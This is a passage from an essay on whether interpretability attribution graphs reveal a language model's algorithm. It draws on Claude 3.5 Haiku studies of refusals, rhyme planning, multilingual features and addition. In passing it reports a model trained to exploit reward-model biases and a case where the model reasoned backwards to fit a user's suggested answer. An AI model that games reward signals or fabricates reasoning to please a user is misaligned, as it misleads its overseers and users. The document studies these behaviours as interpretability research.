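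Their best evidence of a more general mechanism came from comparing prompts. Some heads helped the model confirm that bananas are yellow, and others helped it reject the claim that they are red. The same heads seemed to play similar roles in checking whether 18 + 5 = 23. A sceptic can accept this, since finding it took more than one run. Explaining attention also remains an open problem. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that researchers still lack tools for understanding why a model attends to a particular token, and proposes another method.

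### Inactive features

A default graph shows only features that are active on the prompt, but a model's answer can depend on a feature staying inactive. When a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport an invented person named Michael Batkin plays, the model apologises and says it can't find a record of him. If the user asks about Michael Jordan, the model answers "Basketball".

Lindsey and colleagues traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features. Features that fire on any conversation between a user and the assistant activate this group by default, and features for unfamiliar names activate it further. On the Jordan prompt, features for known people and known answers suppress the group. This leaves the "can't answer" features weaker or inactive, and the default graph omits the inactive ones. Someone reading that graph would see what promotes "Basketball" but could easily miss that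 the model would have declined to answer without the suppression.

The team found the missing features by comparing pairs of prompts about known and unknown people and examining the features active on at least one prompt in each pair. To test the account, they activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt, and the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Other results fitted the account less well. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline to answer about Jordan, and most of the interesting effects required interventions that were strong compared with the features' normal activations. The team concludes that it has found only part of the mechanism.

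The Batkin prompt was therefore part of the explanation of the Jordan prompt. A replacement model has tens of millions of inactive features, and the graph for a single run does not show which of them came close to firing. Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching for features that would become active if one other feature were missing. This search would need only one prompt, but it would mean running the model under altered conditions. It would show what the model would have done under those conditions, which is more than a description of what it did.

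### Groups made for one prompt

Another problem is that the right way to group features into supernodes depends on the prompt. In a graph for a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Lindsey and colleagues put several features in a "Texas" group, including one that fires on text about law and government in Texas. The label is accurate for that prompt but could be misleading for a question about Texan courts.

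Ameisen and colleagues tested whether a seemingly simple label would carry over from one prompt to another. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, as a true "say 'during'" feature would be. They found none, because each feature was active on only some of the prompts. Two graphs could therefore both contain a box labelled "say 'during'" and have no features in common.

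The model may have no general step for saying "during", only separate steps for different contexts, or it may have a general step that the transcoder splits into many narrow features. The test does not decide between these explanations. But the features became less general as the transcoder grew, while the model stayed the same, so the transcoder must cause at least some of the narrowness. This makes the test weak evidence that the model lacks a general step. It is much stronger evidence that matching labels across graphs do not establish a shared mechanism, and it shows that a lack of shared features does not rule one out. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the generality they can detect from shared features as a lower bound.

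### The comparison with a Taylor approximation

Ameisen and colleagues call the local replacement model similar to a Taylor approximation only "in spirit". A Taylor approximation normally matches the original function's slope at the chosen point as well as its value. For example, 6x − 9 has the same value and slope as x² at x = 3.

The local replacement model captures more than a straight-line approximation because its features keep their thresholds, so they can switch on or off when a researcher changes something upstream. But it can also have the wrong slope because it freezes attention. In the invented acronym example, "Digital" contributed its activation (4) times the attention on it (0.8) times 0.625, which is 2. Suppose that raising the activation by 0.1 also raises the attention by 0.01. The contribution becomes 4.1 × 0.81 × 0.625, or about 2.076. With attention frozen, it becomes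 4.1 × 0.8 × 0.625, or 2.05. Freezing attention misses about a third of the increase, and it would miss about the same share of a much smaller increase.

It is also unclear which prompts count as close to the original, whereas 3.1 is obviously closer to 3 than 10 is. Replacing "Jordan" with "Batkin" changes only one word but makes the model apologise instead of answering, while rewriting a whole question may leave its method unchanged. The comparison therefore supports the sceptic's claim that a graph is valid locally, but it does not show how far from the original prompt the graph remains valid.

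### Standards for knowing the algorithm

One proposed test of whether someone understands how a model works in general is whether they can predict what it will do on new inputs. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, accept that some methods adequately explain particular outputs, but argue that safety also requires findings about a system's organisation that hold for untested inputs.

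Their example is CLIP, an image model that would classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Knowing that the label caused the mistake does not explain why CLIP relied on the label rather than the fruit. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond to both pictures and written words, which made it easy to explain the mistake and predict similar ones.

An attribution graph does badly on this test. Researchers have to run the original model on a new prompt before they can make a graph for it, so the graph comes too late to predict the output. A graph from an earlier prompt contains no evidence that the model will treat a similar prompt in the same way, so researchers can only guess that it will.

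A second test is whether the explanation identifies parts that the model reuses. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) places mechanistic interpretability at Marr's algorithmic level and describes its aim as finding reusable structures that can be manipulated with systematic effects across many inputs and conditions. A graph can suggest candidates, but researchers can only find out whether the model reuses them by testing other prompts. The sceptic has to concede that a labelled graph draws on knowledge from outside the run, because researchers label features by looking at many texts that activate them. But that knowledge is about when each feature fires, not whether the features interact in the same way elsewhere.

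The most demanding standard is an explanation of the entire model. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, contrasts local explanations, which justify a specific output, with mechanistic interpretability, which it says aims to explain how the model works as a whole. No single graph could come close to that, since on average fewer than a thousandth of one per cent of the features in the largest Haiku transcoder are active at any one token. But this standard is too strict to help the sceptic much, because no current method meets it for a large language model, and Creel herself allows for partial transparency. The tests of prediction and reuse give the sceptic a stronger case, since even a much more modest general claim would have to pass them.

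### What knowledge of one run is good for

People often need to explain a single error, and a graph can be the right tool for that. When a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Karpathy did not write. Lindsey and colleagues investigated why the model had not responded that it didn't know, as it did when asked about Josh Batson, one of their co-authors. They found that some of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan prompt were weakly active for Karpathy and inhibited the "can't answer" features. None of the "known answer" features were active for Batson. When the team strongly inhibited these features on the Karpathy prompt, the model eventually declined to answer.

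The model therefore probably made the error because it recognised Karpathy's name and responded as if that meant it had the answer. Someone investigating this error may not need to know whether other false citations have the same cause.

Knowing what happened in a run can also show whether an answer rested on sensible grounds. In another case, the user described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and a headache, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances, a sign of preeclampsia, which is a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt did not mention preeclampsia, but the graph included features for it. When the team inhibited those features, the model's top suggestion changed to decreased appetite, which fits a rival diagnosis. The answer therefore depended on a diagnosis that a doctor would consider reasonable.

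Other medical graphs were less clear. When the prompt described a man with swollen ankles and shortness of breath, the model suggested asking about chest pain, but the researchers could not tell from the graph whether it was comparing diagnoses.

One run can show that something happens, but not that it never does. Finding a dishonest step in a graph would be important evidence about a model even if nobody knew how common such steps were. Finding none would be much weaker evidence. Lindsey and colleagues say that with the current method it should reduce suspicion only modestly, because there is a good chance the graph missed the problem.

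### Where a graph falls short of run transparency

Creel includes the hardware and the input data in run transparency, and an attribution graph covers neither fully. If a hardware fault changed an MLP's output during the recorded run, the difference between that output and the transcoder's estimate would go into an error node, where it would look just like an ordinary transcoder error. If researchers made the graph by rerunning the prompt later, perhaps on another machine, the fault might not affect the graph. Creel also wants run transparency to expose problems that arise when software translates a program into machine code, and a graph of features does not describe that translation.

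The graph includes every token of the prompt, but not the source of the text or the training data, which Creel counted when she classified DeepDream. The Karpathy analysis shows that the model recognised a name, but not which training documents made the name familiar.

A graph explains only part of the output, too. A language model usually samples each token at random from the probabilities it computes. The graph can explain why a token had a high probability, but not why it was the one drawn. It also explains only one token at a time, so researchers studying a long reply have to choose which tokens to examine. When Lindsey and colleagues studied refusals, they traced back from the "I" of "I apologize" as a stand-in for the decision to refuse.

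A graph is therefore an incomplete case of run transparency. It also describes the run at a higher level than Creel had in mind, using concepts such as "known answer" instead of hardware and stored data. She put LIME's explanations of single decisions at this higher level and counted them as a type of functional transparency.

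## The view that a graph shows part of the algorithm

If LIME's explanations count as a type of functional transparency, attribution graphs seem to qualify at least as well. On this opposing view, a graph shows part of the algorithm by describing one run. Defenders of this view can add that the features in a graph are parts the model uses on many prompts, and that interventions show what the model would have done in other circumstances.

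### A rule stated in concepts

Creel describes LIME as providing the parts of the algorithm behind one decision, a description that fits an attribution graph better than it fits LIME. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues made a graph for this prompt that amounts to a short piece of reasoning: Dallas is in Texas, the answer should be a capital, and the capital of Texas is Austin.

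On a text task, LIME picks out the input words that matter most, which here would presumably be "Dallas" and "capital". It could not have found "Texas", because a method that looks only at inputs and outputs will miss a word that is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

The main reason to doubt that LIME reveals an algorithm is that the original system never builds LIME's linear model. This doubt applies only partly to attribution graphs. LIME works from outside the system and a graph works from inside the model, but this difference is smaller than it sounds, because a transcoder is also a fitted imitation, and nothing in its training forces its intermediate steps to match those of the MLP layer it imitates. A graph is therefore a chain of small imitations, joined by the model's real attention patterns and residual stream. However, researchers can compare the graph with the original model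 at every layer and then test its steps by intervening on that model. They could not do this with LIME's account of a flu diagnosis, because the diagnostic system may contain nothing that corresponds to LIME's term for sneezing.

LIME has better evidence in one respect, because it queries the classifier on many inputs near the one it explains, whereas an attribution graph uses a single run of the model.

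So anyone who agrees with Creel about LIME should also accept that a well-tested graph gives partial functional transparency. But a sceptic who thinks functional transparency requires wide scope can reject both claims, and the comparison with LIME gives the sceptic no reason to accept either.

### Parts that the model uses again

The argument from reusable parts is that a graph shows one use of parts that are available to the model on every prompt. A feature's encoder vector is the same on every prompt, and it determines when the feature fires on any input, including untested ones. The feature's label is also based on many texts, so a box marked "Texas" gives information about far more than the Dallas prompt.

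Lindsey and colleagues found some of the best evidence for reuse in a model that another team had trained to exploit known biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. In ordinary text, one feature fired almost only on passages about these biases. They then tested the feature on 100 short questions and statements. It fired on all 100 when these were laid out as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, but on only one without that layout.

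This feature and several related ones appeared in graphs for three different behaviors. The model ended a poem with a verse about the poem itself, told someone who had asked about law schools to call 911 if they witnessed a crime, and recommended chocolate as an ingredient for soup. Suppressing the features cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%, and the share of law-school answers that mentioned 911 from 42% to 6%. It also changed "chocolate" to "vegetables", although most of the influence towards "chocolate" came from features unrelated to the biases.

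These are reusable parts in a fairly strong sense, because they were active on all three prompts and also contributed to the behaviour each time. But establishing this took three graphs and many other prompts.

A single prompt can also mislead researchers about what a feature does. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) describes a feature in the small open model Gemma-2-2B that fires on the word "is" in the Dallas prompt. From that prompt alone, it looks like a detector for "is". On five further prompts, it fired on several function words, most strongly on "the" just before "capital city". Birardi and Paulo concluded that it promotes the word "capital".

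The general knowledge in a labelled graph therefore comes from elsewhere. But Creel's categories classify what a person knows, not how they learned it, so someone who reads a well-labelled graph still knows something general about the model. However, the label does not show whether "Texas" leads to "Austin" on other prompts.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Interventions partly answer such questions. In the Dallas graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", and features for the word "capital" activate a "say a capital" group. "Texas" and "say a capital" together activate "say Austin", which raises the score of the answer. The graph also has direct positive edges from "Dallas" to "Austin", which form a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

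Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before testing them on the original model. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model output other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but had little effect on "Texas". When they inhibited "say a capital", the model stopped outputting capitals.

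To replace the intermediate step, they first made a graph for the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and found a "California" group where the first graph had "Texas". In the Dallas prompt, they then inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with other places, though the features for some places that were not American states had to be activated more strongly.

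The swap directly supports the claim that the model would have said "Sacramento" on this prompt if the Texas features had been suppressed and the California features had been active at the chosen strength. Together with the inhibition tests, it also supports the claim that the answer on this prompt depends on which state the model represents. A record of what happened in the run would not establish either claim.

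Several nearby claims do not follow:

- That the Texas step was responsible for most of the push towards "Austin". A strong injection shows that the step can determine the answer, but not how much it contributed relative to the shortcut in the normal run.
- That the model would have said "Austin" by the same route if the prompt had named Houston. The team changed the model's internal state, and a different prompt might change much else.
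- That the model finds the capital for any city by first finding its state. Lindsey and colleagues note that earlier work found two-step recall in some cases but not all.

Creel defines functional transparency by the rules that turn inputs into outputs, so changing the prompt must be distinguished from changing the model's internal state. A counterfactual about the California features becomes a claim about inputs only if someone also knows which inputs activate those features. The Oakland graph shows that one other prompt activates them. The swap is therefore a finding from two graphs, although people often present it as a result about the Dallas prompt.

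Sometimes a graph leads to a correct prediction about new inputs. In one case, a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for help with a problem that required the cosine of 23423, which the model cannot easily compute, and suggested a final answer of 4. The graph showed the model working backwards from that answer. The next step was to multiply by 5, so it reported a cosine of 0.8. If the graph was right, a different hint should have led to different working. Lindsey and colleagues tried other hints, and the model's reasoning consistently arrived at the suggested answer. On a similar problem that required only the square root of 0.64, the graph showed real calculation, and the model gave the correct answer whatever the hint. A person might have guessed the first result without a graph, but the graphs also distinguished the two cases, which is harder to do by guessing.

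Birardi and Paulo tested swaps like the Texas one on a much larger scale, using Gemma-2-2B and one city from each of the 50 states. In one test, they tried to make the model answer Austin instead of the correct capital for each of the other 49 states. This worked for 40 states with their automatic feature groups and for 38 with groups a person had made for the Texas graph. It never worked with random features matched for number and layer. Across all 2,450 pairs of states, they redirected the model in 72.8%. The same procedure worked for 77.8% of pairs in questions about which author created a character, 41.7% in questions about company founders, and 18.9% in questions about painters' first names.

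These results make it much less likely that swapping features redirects the answer on only one prompt. They are weaker evidence for the two-step route. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of city, state and capital features, searched for a strength that worked, and counted the pair as a success if any combination worked. Some combinations change the capital features directly, and a success with those shows nothing about whether the model goes through the state.

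### One poem against "the model never plans ahead"

A graph can also support a conclusion about the algorithm without showing how common a mechanism is. "The model never plans ahead" is a claim about every prompt, so one sound counterexample refutes it. Ruling out a class of algorithms this way gives general knowledge about the model. Going by her similar point about programs that evolve by mutation, Creel would say that this falls well short of knowing the algorithm.

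Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the team expected the model to improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line, and had set out to show that it did not plan.

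The graph for "rabbit" contradicted them. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the second line began, and these later promoted "rabbit" at the end of that line. A second graph, for the word "like", showed that the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". When they injected a "green" feature from another poem, it wrote a line ending in "green".

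Whether this counts as planning depends on the definition. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a demanding one, which requires the model to have an internal representation that causes it both to produce a particular later word or concept and to write a context that suits that word. Its example is a model that represents "Austin" at the word "Texas" in "The capital of Texas is Austin". This representation might well cause the final word, but it would be planning in the full sense only if it also caused the "is". The carrot poem meets both conditions, because changing the "rabbit" features changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

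The parts of this study cover very different numbers of prompts. The graphs for "rabbit" and "like" come from one poem. So does a test in which the team steered at each position in turn and found that only steering at the line break affected the last word. They estimated the probabilities of different endings from 500 samples per experiment, all for the same poem. In the broader test, the team injected "rabbit" and "green" features into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the scoring may have been slightly loose.

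The 70% figure measures how often the model writes towards an ending that researchers supply, not how often it plans. The team found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated, which is more relevant to the model's own behaviour. In the other half, the model may have improvised, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features.

Work on smaller models suggests that a strong injection at the line break does not make every model end the line with the injected word. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, injected rhyme-word features at the line break in four open models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. In one set of tests on Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme at the end did not move towards it. Jacopin chose features by the words they promote, not by tracing back from a completed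 rhyme, so the two experiments are not a perfect match.

Jacopin treats the result as a limit on how far the Claude finding extends, not a refutation, and other studies of open models also give a mixed picture:

- Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, replaced the internal state at the line break with one from a poem that had a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme up to 63% of the time. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did, although a simple classifier could read the coming rhyme from the line break in all three.
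- Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, steered 23 open models, in most cases at the last word of the first line. This changed both the rhyme and the words before it, and they conclude that planning is universal in models from 1 billion parameters upwards.
- Hanna and Ameisen could steer the larger Qwen-3 models, up to 14 billion parameters, towards a new rhyme, but the lines these models wrote did not suit the new rhyme better than the original lines did.

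The last two studies disagree partly about how to test whether a line leads up to its rhyme. Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and checked whether the model restored a word with the intended rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen compared steered and unsteered lines while still steering the model. None of these results undermines the claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned the carrot couplet, but they show how little can be inferred from it about language models in general, or about where in the text another model would store a plan.

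### Three prompts in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese to test whether it uses separate machinery for each language. The three graphs had the same general structure. Features for smallness and for opposites led to features for largeness, while other features represented the language and selected the right word. Of the 27 features in the groups that the team considered multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs, so the importance of shared features varied between prompts.

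The team then changed one part of the computation at a time. They replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym of "small" in the appropriate language each time. Replacing the features for small size with features for heat produced the opposite of "hot" in each language. Replacing the early language features changed the language of the answer. The synonym swap needed six times the features' normal activation, and began to work at about four times.

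This is good evidence against completely separate machinery for each language, at least for this question. Features taken from an English prompt would be unlikely to have the right effect in French and Chinese if the model did not share the relevant steps. The evidence for one complete shared circuit is weaker. The link from "opposite" to "large" appears to run through changes in attention, which the graphs do not show, and the shared features connect more strongly to English answers than to others.

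The team also compared the features active on paragraphs about many topics with those active on translations of the same paragraphs. For each pair of languages, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, and Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. This comparison extends the finding about shared features to a wide range of text. The evidence that those features work together in the same way in each language comes from the interventions, and the detailed interventions concern a single question in three languages.

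### Recognising a part without knowing the whole

A more basic objection to calling any of these findings knowledge of part of an algorithm is that recognising something as a part may require knowing what it is part of.

Suppose one model answers the Dallas question with a general procedure that finds the state for any city and then finds that state's capital. Another model has a large collection of separate associations, including one from Dallas to Texas and one from Texas to Austin. Both could produce the same graph for this prompt, and both could answer "Sacramento" after the swap. The graph cannot show whether "Texas" is the current value of something like a variable, as in the first model, or one entry in a long list, as in the second, because that depends on what the model does with other cities.

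The best reply is that one can identify a step without knowing its role in the whole algorithm. Someone who has seen only the two swaps that bubble sort and insertion sort share on the list 4, 3, 2, 1 can still say that the program compared neighbouring items and exchanged them when they were out of order. This will still be true when they learn which algorithm it was. In the Dallas case, the interventions that changed "Texas" also changed the answer, which is a reason to treat "Texas" as a step and not a by-product. What Creel says about LIME also makes it hard for her to defend the objection.

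The reply succeeds only if the description of the part assumes nothing about the rest of the algorithm. The Dallas graph and its interventions justify one such description, that on this prompt the model represented the state and used it to choose the capital. "The model finds a city's state and then looks up the state's capital" assumes more, because it describes a procedure for every city. The Oakland graph adds one more case in favour of this general description.

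## The view that general claims must come from the weights

Whether "Texas" works like a variable in the Dallas graph depends on what the model does with other cities. A third view is that researchers should settle such questions by studying the model's weights, which are the same for every prompt. If the model has a general procedure for finding capitals, the weights must contain it, while a graph shows only the connections the model used on one prompt.

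Some of the researchers who developed attribution graphs are sympathetic to this view. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that Anthropic's team turned to graphs mainly to avoid a problem with reading the weights directly. They also think the most ambitious kind of interpretability still requires analyzing the whole model. In Creel's terms, a full list of features and their connections would be the map of parts that she says a person needs to follow every path. But she also warns that people can know all the parts of a program without seeing its algorithm, so someone would also have to be able to understand the listed connections.

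### Virtual weights

By the time a target feature t reads from the residual stream, the stream contains everything that an earlier feature s has written at that position. Let d(s, ℓ) be the vector that s writes to layer ℓ per unit of activation, and let e(t) be the target's encoder vector. If s first writes at layer m and t reads at layer n, then s contributes its activation a(s) times

V(s→t) = [ d(s, m) + d(s, m+1) + … + d(s, n−1) ] · e(t)

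This number is the virtual weight between the two features. It depends only on the transcoder's vectors, so it is the same on every prompt. An edge in an attribution graph adds the routes through attention heads:

A(s→t) = a(s) · V(s→t) + a(s) · (weight of the routes through attention)

The first term applies only when both features are active at the same position. In the invented acronym example, the virtual weight was 0.625, but "Digital" and its target were at different positions, so the whole edge of 2 came through the attention head. If they had been at the same position, the first term would have been 4 × 0.625, or 2.5.

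Dunefsky and colleagues used this separation of activations from weights in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) to study how a model completes a range of years with a later year. They used the weights to compute how strongly each possible first year would activate a feature, then compared this with the answers that the feature promoted. The most important features seemed to fire on years in a certain range and promote the years that followed. This description covers every possible first year, whereas a graph would cover only the one in its prompt.

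### Interference

Many virtual weights seem to be meaningless. The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are features, so the features' vectors cannot all be at right angles. In two dimensions, for instance, a third vector must overlap with at least one of the first two. Nearly every pair of features therefore has a nonzero virtual weight between them, even if the features are unrelated. Researchers call these accidental connections interference.

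In Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer model, many of the largest virtual weights of a "say a game name" feature connected it to features with no clear relation to games. They also checked a sample of 1,000 features on about 150 million tokens of text, and a significant proportion of even the largest positive weights connected features that were never active together in that text. This suggests interference but doesn't prove it, because that text may not have included the rare cases where those connections matter.

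Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) describe a clearer case in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They trained a one-layer model that can complete "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". The prompt's last token is "IN", and the largest virtual weight from "IN" to the output promotes "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make the model's predictions worse. It usually does little damage because other paths outweigh it.

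It is debatable whether interference belongs to the model's algorithm. Olah and colleagues consider two definitions. The first defines interference as the difference between the actual weights and those that a larger model, with room for every feature, would have learned. The second counts a weight as interference if removing it would not make the model's predictions worse. Both definitions treat interference as noise that training failed to remove. But the connections are real, and they may help explain adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. An account of the algorithm that leaves them out may be accurate for ordinary text but wrong for unusual prompts. Olah and colleagues think alignment research can probably ignore interference, but they are not fully convinced.

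### Two corrections and their cost

One way to filter out interference is to ask which features are active together. Ameisen and colleagues tried two measures. Expected residual attribution, or ERA, multiplies the virtual weight by the source's average activation, counting only tokens on which the target is active:

ERA(s→t) = V(s→t) · E[ a(s) if a(t) > 0, otherwise 0 ]

Here E means the average over many tokens of text. Weak activations are often hard to interpret, so the second measure gives more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active. This is target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

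TWERA(s→t) = V(s→t) · E[ a(s) · a(t) ] / E[ a(t) ]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sample has four tokens. The target has an activation of 4 on token 1 and 1 on token 2, and is inactive on the others. Four sources connect to it:

| Source | Virtual weight | Where active | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | token 3, at 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 0.5 | token 1, at 2 | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| R | 0.5 | token 2, at 2 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
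| N | −3 | token 4, at 2 | 0 | 0 |

For Q, the average of the product of the two activations is 8 ÷ 4 = 2, and the target's average activation is 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25. Its TWERA is therefore 0.5 × 2 ÷ 1.25, or 0.8. P has the largest positive weight, but both measures remove it because it is never active with the target.

Both measures also remove N, which may be a mistake. If N keeps the target inactive on token 4, it is an important part of the mechanism, but the more reliably it suppresses the target, the less often the two features are active together. The "known answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku can switch off the "can't answer" features in this way, so a map based on these measures could miss one of the model's more important connections.

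The other drawback is that the scores depend on the text again. Q and R have the same virtual weight, and their TWERA scores differ only because of where they were active. In practice, many connections with tiny virtual weights had high TWERA scores, so the correction did much more than remove interference. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) objects that the measure is sensitive to the choice of dataset. ERA is close to an average over many attribution graphs, without the attention routes. It can support a claim about how the model usually works on a certain kind of text, which is much more than one graph can support, but the weights were appealing because they hold for every prompt.

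The corrected map can still be useful. When Ameisen and colleagues ranked the connections of the "say a game name" feature by TWERA, many more of them made sense.

### One sum

Ameisen and colleagues avoided these corrections in their study of addition by using only a small set of prompts. They began with a graph for "calc: 36+59=", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "95". For each feature active on the equals sign, they drew a 100-by-100 grid showing how active it was for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. A feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, and one that depends on last digits as a regular pattern of dots.

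The graph has several parallel paths. On the last-digit path, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. On the magnitude paths, features for the approximate size of each number lead to features for a sum of about 92. The paths converge on features for sums ending in 95, which promote the answer.

The team calls the features for pairs of inputs lookup-table features, and there is a mathematical reason why the model needs something like them. Before the threshold, a feature's input is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second, plus a constant. Write f(x, y) for this input. Then

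f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same four contributions. If a feature fires for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, both terms on the left are above its threshold, so at least one term on the right must be too. The feature would therefore also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, whose sums are 4 and 6. No feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step, and the model has to recognise particular combinations first.

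Interventions on the original model mostly matched the graph. When the team suppressed the "ends in 6" features, the whole last-digit path weakened and the magnitude path stayed mostly intact. The output was 98, which kept the tens digit and had the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but it gave 91. Ameisen and colleagues therefore warn against reading too much into the exact digits. Suppressing the magnitude features weakened the magnitude path and left the last-digit path alone. The interventions are thus good evidence that the two paths are separate for this sum, but the precise rule for combining them is less certain.

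### Ten thousand sums

The team then turned to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They kept only the features active on at least 10 of these prompts and looked at the virtual weights between them. Most of the connections now made sense. Features that detect one of the numbers feed lookup-table features, which feed features for properties of the sum, which promote the answer. Features for answers ending in 5, for instance, receive input from the features for both 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, a combination that could not appear in the graph for 36 + 59.

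This is probably the best published example of generalising from a single graph. The choice of features still depends on data, but the data cover every prompt in the set, so no important case is missing. Claude 3.5 Haiku gets all 10,000 sums right. The smaller 18-layer model gets 98.6% right and has similar but less precise features.

The interventions concerned 36 + 59, so the evidence that the original model uses the wider circuit comes mostly from the replacement model's weights. The virtual weights also leave out the attention heads that bring the two numbers to the equals sign, so they describe how the model combines the numbers but not how it finds them.

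### Heuristics and clocks

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) explains addition differently, based on a study of individual neurons in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to reproduce most of the models' arithmetic. Most of these neurons follow a simple rule, or heuristic. One neuron, for example, responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. On "226 − 68 =", it slightly raises the scores of the correct answer, 158, and nearby numbers, and neurons with other rules narrow the choice.

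Nikankin and colleagues' automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one heuristic. Removing all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the relevant prompts by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. They conclude that the models rely on a "bag of heuristics" rather than on memorised answers or a robust algorithm. The researchers chose the types of heuristic after looking at the neurons, so different types might have given a different result.

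Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a much tidier method in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. In their account, the models represent a number by its position along a line and by its angle on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. To add two numbers, a model adds their angles, as if turning the hand of a clock. On the circle that repeats every 100, each unit adds 3.6 degrees. The number 36 is at 129.6 degrees and 59 is at 212.4 degrees. Their sum is 342 degrees, the angle for 95.

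To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of the most important neurons in GPT-J with values that their formula predicted. This gave about 75% of the performance of the real values. But they could not find the step that adds the angles, and they say the clock may be only one of several methods the models use.

The two teams studied two of the same models, so differences between models cannot fully explain their disagreement. They may be describing the same computation in different units. Ameisen and colleagues think their findings fit both accounts. Their features resemble many of Nikankin's heuristics but form successive stages, so they call the result a "graph of heuristics" instead of a bag. Their last-digit path also does roughly the same job as the circle that repeats every 10 in the clock account. But some of their features, such as one for sums that begin with 9, do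 not fit the clock.

More recent work supports the idea that one explanation can include both neurons and clocks. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) identified 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that help add numbers. The neurons fall into separate clusters, and each cluster computes the sum for a circle of a different size. The model also uses these neurons for questions about months, weekdays and hours. This finding locates, in at least one model, the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find.

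A more serious objection to most of this literature is that nobody has found a representation that researchers can change so that the model outputs the right new digits and also updates the carry (*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, 2026). The sum 36 + 59 involves a carry, because 6 + 9 is 15. The published interventions do not test it, because 9 + 9 and 6 + 6 also carry, and the tens digit stayed at 9 both times. A better test would make the model treat 59 as 52, which removes the carry, and see whether it answers 88.

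### An algorithm or a kludge

Whether a model that adds by combining heuristics has an algorithm depends on the definition. Nikankin and colleagues deny that it does, but they mean a robust method that works for numbers of any length, such as the column addition children learn. Creel's definition is less demanding, and a collection of heuristics can meet it if there is a definite way of combining them. Even a table of all 10,000 answers would be an algorithm in her sense.

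Unlike her kludges, the main structure of Haiku's addition circuit has a theoretical justification. If the magnitude path is never wrong by more than 4 and the last-digit path is always right, then choosing the number nearest the estimate with that last digit always gives the correct sum. The correct sum is at most 4 away from the estimate, and every other number with the same last digit is at least 6 away, because such numbers are at least 10 apart. For example, an estimate of 92 and a last digit of 5 give 95.

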